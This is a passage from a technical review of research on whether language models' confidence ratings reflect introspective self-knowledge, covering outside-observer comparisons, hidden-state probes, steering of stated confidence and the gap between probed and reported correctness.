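- Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that notices from its last few sentences that it keeps mentioning bread is drawing an inference that any reader could draw.
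- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the description comes from that representation. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about its own state.

Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion, although some Claude models detected concepts he planted in their hidden states about 20% of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same criteria and tests grounding by changing hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed.

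A correct report may not be enough to establish metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually large. The rule would often be right, but it would work like any other feature detector. The researchers have no direct test to distinguish metacognitive representation from this kind of detection, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

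The table applies the definitions to four ways a model might arrive at a rating of 80%. It treats the rating as a report on how well founded the model's answer is.

| Source of the rating | Causal account (Comșa and Shanahan) | Advantage over outsiders (Song and colleagues) | Four criteria (Lindsey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look of the question | No | No | No, it isn't grounded |
| Ten answers written out of the user's sight, eight of which agree | Yes, if accurate | No, an outsider can do the same | No, it relies on written answers |
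| An internal evaluation of the answer, but another model of the same size predicts errors equally well | Yes, if accurate | No | Only with a metacognitive representation |
| An internal evaluation that no outsider can match at the same cost | Yes, if accurate | Yes | Only with a metacognitive representation |

Comșa and Shanahan discuss a case like the second row and accept it. The word "accurate" also rules out some ratings that track an internal state. The earlier model that reports 0.8 + 0.2s tracks its internal signal exactly, but it would fail any definition that requires accuracy, because it gives 84% to answers with a 20% chance of being right.

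Under Song and colleagues' definition, whether a rating qualifies depends largely on the outsider's tools. An outsider who is allowed to run the model can apply a trained probe to its hidden states, which adds only a few thousand multiplications, fewer than the model needs to write one more token. If the probe predicted errors better than the rating did, the rating would not qualify, even if both relied on the same state. The same rating might qualify if outsiders had only the text.

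A more general objection is that the causal account isn't about introspection. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* describes a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust the heat and send readings to the owner's phone. The system monitors, regulates and reports its own states, but nobody thinks it introspects. Zakharova also argues that current models have no lasting subject to do the introspecting, and that they judge their temperature from public text. A model could therefore recognise a high temperature without identifying it as its own. A defender of the causal account could reply that a thermostat's states, unlike a person's, are not mental, but Zakharova answers that the monitoring process could be identical in both.

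If she is right, a confidence rating could depend on an internal state that also governs when the model declines to answer, without the model introspecting. But her argument does not affect the three claims about tracking. A thermostat's reading tracks the temperature of a room whether or not the thermostat introspects, and a hospital that uses confidence ratings needs only this kind of tracking.

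### First-order and second-order confidence

Decision neuroscience offers a distinction that is easier to test. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) models a person who must say whether something is moving left or right. The true direction d is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person's internal evidence is X = d + noise, and they choose "right" if X is above zero.

In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same X that made the choice. If both directions are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the choice is correct is

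confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|))

This gives 52% for X = 0.05 and 88% for X = 1. The result cannot fall below 50%, because the person would have chosen "left" if the evidence had favoured it.

In a second-order account, confidence depends on the choice itself and on a second signal, which may be partly correlated with X. Suppose this signal is as noisy as X, with independent noise. The person chooses "right", but the second signal is −1.5. On its own, that signal implies a 5% chance that "right" is correct. But a person with this much noise chooses correctly 84% of the time, so the choice is also evidence. Together, they imply a 21% chance, so the person now thinks they have probably made a mistake.

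Confidence below 50% doesn't prove that a system is second-order, though. Fleming and Daw also consider a postdecisional account, in which evidence that arrives after the choice adds to the original X and can also reverse the person's opinion. Only the second-order account predicts that making a choice will itself change confidence. Fleming and Daw point to an anagram experiment in which people's ratings separated right from wrong answers better when they decided before rating. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar improvement in two further experiments.

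Kumaran and colleagues treat log-probability confidence as the first-order signal in language models. With greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token, so they argue that a first-order system has no basis for rejecting its own answer. A second-order system could write "Uruguay", evaluate the completed answer and find another country more likely. They compare this to recognising that a name is wrong after failing to recall the right one. In their experiments, Gemma 3 27B rejected some of its own wrong answers, and its confidence ratings were much better than log-probabilities at predicting which ones.

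The prediction needs some care when there are more than two possible answers. A model might give "Uruguay" a probability of 20% and every other country less. A first-order system could then rate "Uruguay" as probably wrong, even though it gives no other answer a higher probability. It is stronger evidence if the model rates a different answer above the one it has just chosen. Even that could result from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable complete answer. If one answer starts with a token of probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.30. Another answer that starts with a token of probability 0.4 and continues with certainty has a probability of 0.40, but greedy decoding misses it because its first token is less probable.

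As a task gets easier, confidence often rises on correct answers and falls on errors. The gap between answer scores in Qwen 2.5 7B followed this well-known pattern in all three of Kumaran and colleagues' simple picture tasks. Fleming and Daw show that first-order, postdecisional and second-order systems can all produce the pattern, so it cannot distinguish between the accounts either.

"Second-order" also has a stronger meaning in the debate about introspection. Singh and colleagues use it for a state that represents something about another state of the model, such as "my answer was a guess". An evaluation of whether "Uruguay" fits the question could be second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense even if it is about football rather than the model's own state. Fleming and Daw describe second-order confidence as computationally equivalent to judging someone else's performance, and Kadavath and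 colleagues' models could judge answers written by other models. A rating based on such an evaluation would depend on a state inside the model, but might give the model no advantage over an outsider who had read the same question and answer.

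## Can an outside observer predict correctness just as well?

To test whether a model is better than an outside observer at predicting when its own answers are right, researchers have a second model predict the first one's errors. Both models receive the same question, and sometimes the same answer. If the second model separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, the first model's self-knowledge may only be an estimate of how hard each question is.

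If model A predicts its own errors better than model B predicts them, A may just be better at judging any model's answers, as stronger models tend to be. Each model should therefore predict both its own errors and the other's. A's lead over B is stronger evidence of self-knowledge if it is larger on A's errors than on B's. By that standard, the two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared in 2022 showed at most a slight advantage in predicting their own errors.

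### How far shared difficulty goes

Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 300, and each is right on 100 that the other gets wrong. Someone who knows only B's results could predict that A answers correctly on exactly the questions B did. That prediction would be correct for 800 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, although it uses no information about A.

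Signs of uncertainty in a single model also reflect this shared difficulty. Bao and colleagues measured a maths problem's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong, then looked only at problems the model under study had answered correctly. The more that model's answers changed when they reworded a problem, the more often other models failed on it (a rank correlation of 0.49). The correlation was 0.54 for solution length, but only 0.14 for the model's average uncertainty about each token. A signal from one model's behaviour can therefore predict its errors without being specific to that model.

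Different models may also be confident in the same wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports signs of this overlap between GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, but the evidence comes from only 46 science questions.

### Yes-or-no judgements from 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) measured how much of a model's confidence is shared with other models. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer the questions in six benchmarks, and compared the replies with their results. One benchmark, SQuAD, normally supplies a passage containing the answer, but they removed the passages and asked the models whether they could answer without them.

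Yes-or-no replies can hide agreement between models. Two models might rank 100 questions from easiest to hardest in the same order, but one says yes to the easiest 70 and the other to the easiest 30. They would disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their replies would be 0.43, even though they differ only in how easy a question must be before they say yes. Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how similar the underlying rankings are after allowing for different thresholds. It would be 1 in this example.

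Moran and Whiting then looked for common factors behind the correlations. On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the models differed mainly in their thresholds. One factor also dominated, though less strongly, on a set of exam questions and a set of legal tasks. They treat their factor analysis of the maths and coding results as exploratory because those results violated the method's assumptions.

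Numerical ratings can show the same difference in thresholds. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a task of identifying authors by age. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, and a rating was more useful for identifying the model than for predicting whether its answer was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for three of the others.

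On SQuAD, one factor explained about 68% of the variation in correctness, so success nearly followed a single scale. This would make a single shared scale of confidence reasonable too. Moran and Whiting therefore checked whether the two scales ranked the questions in the same order. They repeated the comparison on contested questions only, where 10% to 90% of models succeeded and 10% to 90% said yes. The table gives the correlation between the two scales.

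| Benchmark | When the model judged | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | Before answering | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Before answering | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench (legal tasks) | Before answering | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| OmniMath (olympiad maths) | Before answering | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | Before answering | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MathBench (maths) | Before answering | 0.21 | 0.00 |
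| MathBench (maths) | After succeeding with extra material | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Most of the agreement between confidence and success came from questions that were easy or impossible for nearly every model. Some of the drop is expected, since removing the extremes from two related scales usually weakens their correlation. The last row is an exception, from a test in which the model judged whether it could have solved the problem without the extra material.

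A further test compared the models in pairs, checking whether a model that said it could answer a question did better than one that said it could not. On SQuAD, the correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in success averaged only 0.037, where 1 is perfect agreement. Moran and Whiting then shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each reply attached to its result. This preserved each model's calibration but removed anything the models had in common. The shuffled data gave clearly higher correlations than the real data, so most of the real calibration was shared between models.

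Among models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench. There it was concentrated in pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length, with a median of 0.129. Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could. In those cases their confidence came from the attempt, and anyone who read it would have had the same evidence.

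For one or two models per benchmark, Moran and Whiting also asked each question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence. They compared this with the consensus, the average of all the models' single replies. The consensus predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the consensus and 0.622 for Haiku's own judgements. However, the consensus included replies from stronger models, and averaging many replies removes noise, so a single outside model might not have done as well.

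These results are evidence against large differences in self-knowledge between models, but yes-or-no answers don't show degrees of confidence. Most of the judgements also came before there was an answer to evaluate.

### Training one model to predict another

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on past results to predict whether each model's answers to exam questions were right. The prediction was the probability of the word "yes". One version of each predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each combination.

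| Predictor | Model whose answers it predicts | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was better at predicting whether both models' answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute its lead in the cases where the answer was visible to the fact that it knows more, so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong. Across five model families, they found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness.

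The question-only scores are consistent with models having a small advantage in predicting their own correctness. Qwen led Llama by 0.031 when predicting itself and by 0.006 when predicting Llama, a difference of 0.025. Two pairs of smaller models show the same pattern, with differences of 0.010 and 0.018. Differences this small could be due to chance, and even if they are real, they are much smaller than the gain from seeing the answer.

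When the answer was visible, the pattern reversed, with Qwen leading by 0.054 on its own answers and 0.087 on Llama's. One possible reason is that a model may repeat the error behind a wrong answer when it reviews that answer, while a different model may catch it. In a test of five models without training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model, but its lowest score was for its own correctness.

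Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on its own record. The version trained on all eight records had about eight times as many examples, so the comparison shows that other models' records transfer but does not isolate their value. Another version saw the question and the chosen option. Leaving out the answering model's name lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

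### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can miss private knowledge because models succeed and fail on many of the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A second model can therefore predict the first model's success fairly well from signs of its own success, and these signs may mask any private information the first model has about itself.

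Their experiment used probes instead of asking the models for predictions. They gave each question to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and recorded the hidden states at its last token, before the model answered. To predict Llama's correctness, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on Gemma's and Qwen's. They used the same labels for all the probes, which marked whether Llama had answered correctly.

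Gemma was the only model whose own hidden states gave an advantage in predicting its correctness on the full set of factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so they were probably more informative in general. On maths, no model's own hidden states gave an advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues then took the same probes, which were trained on all the questions, and tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They deliberately did not retrain the probes on this subset, because Llama is right there exactly when Gemma is wrong. A retrained probe could predict Llama's results by detecting Gemma's signs of its own success and reversing them, without any information specific to Llama.

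With this test, a model's own hidden states predicted its factual correctness better than another model's did in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The advantage was about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. In a rerun that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as an outsider, the raw AUROC differences for the original three models were 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. The largest difference was for Gemma on trivia questions, where the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the best outsider's. Using the best layer instead of averaging over layers raised that difference to 0.081.

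The test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Its probe, trained on the full set, learns to treat signs of the outsider's own success as signs that the other model will succeed. On contested questions, those signs all predict the wrong outcome. Part of the gap may therefore come from these misleading signs rather than from better information in the model's own states. Still, the result suggests that hidden states carry information specific to each model, because two models that represented only shared difficulty, and represented it equally well, should have tied.

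The advantage was near zero in early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onward. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether a model has retrieved a fact from memory, which could differ between models with different training data. When they reduced the questions to names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of the probes' performance may therefore come from detecting the model's familiarity with the people and things a question mentions.

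No such advantage appeared in maths, even on contested problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that difficulty in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model. Timing may also matter, because the probes read the hidden state before the model began a solution of up to 2,048 tokens, and that state might contain no sign of an error made halfway through.

The experiment shows that the hidden states contain a weak private signal. It cannot show that confidence ratings use this signal, because the models never gave any ratings. Moran and Whiting's models could have had the same kind of signal without their replies reflecting it. The result also may not satisfy Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, since the researchers' probe made the predictions rather than the model.

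### Observers who read the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives an outside observer more information. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied how this text affects confidence ratings, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and 270 questions about facts and maths. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped early.

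With no reasoning, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.851. Accuracy also improved, but that does not explain the whole change. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

Podolak and Verma considered whether the model reads its confidence from a hidden state or has to explore possible answers in writing and base its rating on what comes up. As a comparison, they had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning and measured how much the answers varied. This variation predicted correctness on the factual questions with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of the model's ratings after a similar number of tokens.

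A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read only the reasoning and predicted DeepSeek's final answer and confidence. The spread of its predictions served as an uncertainty score. At the longest reasoning length, this score predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings. Because a model that saw only the reasoning could predict the errors nearly as well as the ratings did, the ratings' accuracy is not evidence that DeepSeek has private access to its internal states.

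The test does not establish Podolak and Verma's further conclusion that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty. DeepSeek's ratings and the reader's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently despite similar AUROCs. The ratings may contain information that the reader missed, and the reader may have used its own knowledge of the subject. An internal state could also have shaped the reasoning, for instance by leading the model to consider more alternatives when its first answer was poorly founded. The reader would then have detected the effects of that state in the text.

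Poor ratings without reasoning are also only weak evidence that the model lacks an internal signal. Ashuach and colleagues' probes predicted factual correctness well above chance on the full datasets, using other models' hidden states from before the answer. DeepSeek's hidden states may have contained similar information that its ratings didn't reflect.

A more direct test is to predict correctness from the reasoning alone, then add the model's rating and see whether the prediction improves. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) did this with three reasoning models, tracking how the meaning of the text moved towards an answer during the reasoning. The rating added information in only 6 of 18 open-ended settings. In the other 12, there was no evidence that the rating contained anything an outsider could not get from the text.

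Even if a confidence rating doesn't improve an outside observer's predictions, it may depend on a hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues found that swapping the hidden state just after the answer changed the confidence rating in the reasoning model Magistral Small, even though the rating followed a long chain of thought.

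## What probes read in the hidden state and what the model says

The poor ratings DeepSeek gave before reasoning may have left out information that its hidden states contained. Testing this requires a probe and ratings for the same model on the same questions.

### Training and testing a correctness probe

Researchers usually train a correctness probe by logistic regression, on hidden states labelled by whether the model's answer was right. For a hidden state h, the method finds a list of weights w and a constant b so that

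p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

comes out near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Because w has as many entries as h, researchers also treat it as a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

The meaning of p depends on the label used to train the probe and the position of the hidden state it uses. Some probes predict whether one particular answer is right, while others predict how often the model succeeds over many attempts at a question. Like a rating given before the answer, a probe that uses hidden states from before the answer can only estimate the chance of success.

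A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 1,000 training answers perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the probe on new questions. They also have to keep all the answers to one question together, in either the training set or the test set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper's results were too high because related examples had ended up in both sets. Trying dozens of layers and reporting the best test score would also overstate the probe's performance, so researchers need separate data to choose the layer.

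### Probes and ratings on the same answers

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, had six models answer trivia questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They also trained a random forest, a more flexible classifier than a linear probe, on the hidden state at the first token of the answer. The table gives the share of answers that each method correctly predicted to be right or wrong, with the hidden-state results taken from the best layer.

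| Model | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Confidence rating | Hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 74.9% |

The classifier did better than the model's own ratings for five of the six models, but worse for Llama 3 8B. Some of the classifier's lead may come from its training on about 5,200 graded answers.

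In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared confidence ratings, probes and agreement among ten sampled answers in the Qwen2.5 family. They trained their probes to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree rather than whether an answer was right. On 842 questions with all three measures, the ratings and the probe had nearly the same expected calibration error (0.033 and 0.034). But the probe had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.152 against 0.171, because it separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Agreement scored better than both, at 0.147. Since 28% of the answers were right, a constant rating of 28% would have scored 0.202.

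The raw ratings were almost unrelated to the other two measures, with a pooled correlation of 0.086. They also depended heavily on the format. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.126, so no fixed internal quantity can agree closely with both. A weak correlation between a probe and one set of ratings may therefore reflect the wording of the request as much as a gap between what the model represents and what it reports.

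### One direction for accuracy, another for the rating

Miao and Ungar compared the directions themselves in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from four datasets covering maths, exam subjects, trivia and common misconceptions. They used three prompts to have each model only solve the problem, only state how confident it was that it could solve it, or, with the joint prompt, give a rating and then a solution.

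They measured accuracy by sampling 50 answers to each question and counting the correct ones. Their probes used ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. The probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written an answer.

The detailed figures are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been tuned to follow instructions. On the solve-only prompt, the hidden state's position along the probe's direction at layer 21 had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy grouped into bins. On new questions, the accuracy probe predicted 55% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.55). A similar probe for the ratings, trained on states from the rating-only prompt, reached an R² of 0.85.

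The two lists of weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being correct separately from the confidence it expresses, and that it has the information for a good rating but does not use it when writing one.

### What orthogonal directions can show

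Probes at right angles can have strongly related outputs. Suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8 across questions. A probe for x₁ has the weights (1, 0) and a probe for x₂ has the weights (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0, but their outputs are x₁ and x₂, which correlate at 0.8. In general, for probes with weights w₁ and w₂,

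correlation of outputs = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The ordinary cosine leaves out Σ, as if all the numbers varied equally and independently.

Hidden states are far from that. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that states with 8,192 numbers varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on one kind of text and tested them on others. When calculated on the test data, the formula above explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In one of their simulations, the ordinary cosine explained only 1%.

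Noise in the fitted probes also pushes their cosines towards 0. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of 0. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses why regression without a penalty picks up this noise. The regression weights each main direction in the data by that direction's covariance with the target, divided by the variance along it. A direction along which the states hardly vary can therefore get a large weight from a small coincidence. A ridge penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One control would be to train two accuracy probes on separate halves of the questions. If those two probes also had a cosine near 0, the small cosine between accuracy and rating probes would be little evidence that they read different things.

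The direction also depends on the method used to find it. Instead of using probe weights, a researcher could average the hidden states with high x₁, subtract the average of those with low x₁, and do the same for x₂. If x₁ and x₂ follow a normal distribution, the resulting directions are proportional to (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Their cosine is 0.98, while the cosine between the probe weights for the same data is 0. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes how correlated features can make a classifier's direction differ from the direction that represents the feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two directions can be almost at right angles unless the vectors' lengths are restricted.

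One pair of directions might miss shared structure, so Miao and Ungar ran four further checks. They extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for ratings, this time from matched hidden states. The table compares their results with what each check would give in the example of x₁ and x₂, where x₁ stands for accuracy and x₂ for the rating.

| Check | Two numbers correlated at 0.8 | Measured result |
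|---|---|---|
| Average angle between the two sets of directions | 90° | 76° to 80° (79° for random sets) |
| Share of the rating probe's R² left after removing the accuracy directions | 100% | 96% to 99% |
| Highest correlation between combinations of the two sets | 0.80 | 0.40 at most |
| R² for ratings, using only the accuracy directions | 0.64 | 0.056 at most |

The angle and removal checks suggest separate signals even in the example, so they cannot rule out a strong correlation. The low values from the other two checks, which can rule one out, are much better evidence of separation than the cosine. Some overlap remains, since the highest correlation is between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers.

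A low correlation between the two probes' outputs may also only reflect how poorly the ratings track accuracy. A probe that predicts the ratings with an R² of 0.85 nearly reproduces them, so if the ratings hardly follow accuracy, its output will hardly follow an accuracy probe's output either. To learn more, researchers would need to compare the correlation between the probes' outputs with the correlation between the ratings and accuracy. They would also need to change the hidden state along the accuracy direction and see whether the rating changes.

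### When the model rates and solves together

With the rating-only prompt, Miao and Ungar also calculated two directions from differences in average hidden states, one between questions the model rated high and low, and the other between questions with high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21, so high ratings went with hidden states somewhat like those for questions the model could solve. With the joint prompt, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as engagement rather than difficulty, which inflates its confidence on hard problems.

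However, the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and under the joint prompt the model was told to give its rating first. The change must therefore come from the prompt's instructions or from a change in which questions fell into the high and low groups. If the model gave higher ratings to problems it was more likely to fail, subtracting one group's average from the other's could produce opposed directions even if reasoning did not interfere. Comparing the correlation between ratings and accuracy under the two prompts would test this explanation.

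### Steering the rating

Miao and Ungar also tested whether a direction in the hidden state could change the rating. They asked each question with eleven versions of the rating-only prompt, ten of which added a note. In one note, they told the model to assume it was probably wrong unless the problem was trivial, and in others they encouraged it to trust its reasoning. To find the direction, they took each question's average hidden state when the rating was above 75%, subtracted the average when it was below 25%, and averaged the differences over questions.

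They added this vector to the hidden state while the model wrote its rating. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. The table gives the average ratings for maths problems and trivia questions. The vector used for the trivia questions was calculated only from maths.

| Model | Maths: −0.75 | Maths: 0 | Maths: +0.75 | Trivia: −0.75 | Trivia: 0 | Trivia: +0.75 |
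|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 | 6.0 | 24.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 10.8 | 41.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.7 | 59.2 | 64.3 |

The maths vector also changed ratings on trivia, though its effect on Qwen was small, so it cannot simply encode mathematical content. Vectors from the base models also changed the ratings of the instruction-tuned versions. At a strength of −0.75, the tuned Llama's average rating fell from 87.8 to 11.4.

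The ratings clearly depend on something this vector changes, but that may not be the model's evaluation of the question. The contrast was between prompts that encouraged high or low numbers for the same question. This removes difficulty as a confounder, but it also removes any differences between questions in how well founded the model's confidence is. The vector could represent an instruction to be cautious, or just raise the scores of larger numbers. Steering this strong might also disturb other processing. Under the joint prompt, the model's accuracy fell as the effect on the rating grew. The researchers later used the accuracy probe to set the steering for each question, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a probe's output as a training target for the ratings. Both methods create a match between probe and rating, so their success does not show that the match existed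 before.

### Stated probabilities in forecasting

A probe can also be better calibrated than a rating without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model read a question and some news articles, reasoned in text, and gave an answer with a probability that it was correct. The researchers trained a probe on hidden states at layer 21, combined over many tokens of the reasoning, to predict whether the forecast would be right.

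On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. Forecasts given a probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given 75% were right only 44% of the time. But the probe and the stated probabilities had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76.

The probe's lower expected calibration error (ECE) does not necessarily mean that its outputs contain information the ratings lacked. Someone who had the same forecasts, marked right or wrong, could relabel "93%" as 70% and "75%" as 44%, which would improve the ratings' calibration without changing the order of the forecasts. Training on those forecasts had already fitted the probe's outputs to the right scale. The probe still had a lower ECE on two new sets of questions, although ECE rose for both measures on news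 from Al Jazeera (to 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for the ratings).

Two general-purpose models gave stronger evidence that the hidden state contains information missing from the stated probabilities. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probabilities. The gap remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed forecasts whose reasoning had already stated a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROCs were 0.768 and 0.669, but the gap that remained after a similar check could have been due to chance.

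A probe could exploit features of the prompt here. The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they did not. Probes that used only the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so much of the signal may reflect whether the articles contained a promising candidate, which a careful reader could often notice too.

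Sarfati and colleagues also removed real articles or added misleading ones and measured how the probe's reading and the stated probability changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability without changing the written reasoning, and the probe's reading usually moved the same way. The two measures are evidently related, though both may simply have responded to the change in the articles.

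### Planted errors that ratings do not report

A probe and a rating may also disagree because they measure different things. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, they replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. A probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model.

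The models' ratings collapsed to two values, one at each end of the scale, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. Goel and colleagues call the rating a "binary plausibility filter", meaning that it sorts answers by whether they look acceptable, not by how reliable the chain of steps is. They describe the contrast with the probe as "knowing but not saying".

But the probe was trained to detect a planted error in an earlier step, while the rating concerned confidence in an answer. Among the altered problems, the probe's score was no better than chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53. The planted errors also caused few of the failures. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems, and the errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, so even a good rating of the final answer might barely change because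 of them. A more direct test of "knowing but not saying" would be to ask the model whether the earlier step was correct.

Some of the probe's success came from the visible numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B, averaging the initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave an AUROC of about 0.91. However, the hidden state at the last token gave 0.50 (chance level) before the first layer and much more after it, so the model brought information about the error to that position. A probe trained on four types of error also detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, whichever type was left out, including answers that were off by 1. The models therefore seem to represent something general about inconsistent steps, even if it doesn't determine their final answers.

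### What else a probe may be reading

Features of the question account for much of what probes predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with classifiers given only features of the prompt. Using hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, no more than the variation between test runs. It improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make up an answer by 7.4 points. The model's own processing determines whether it refuses, whereas correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

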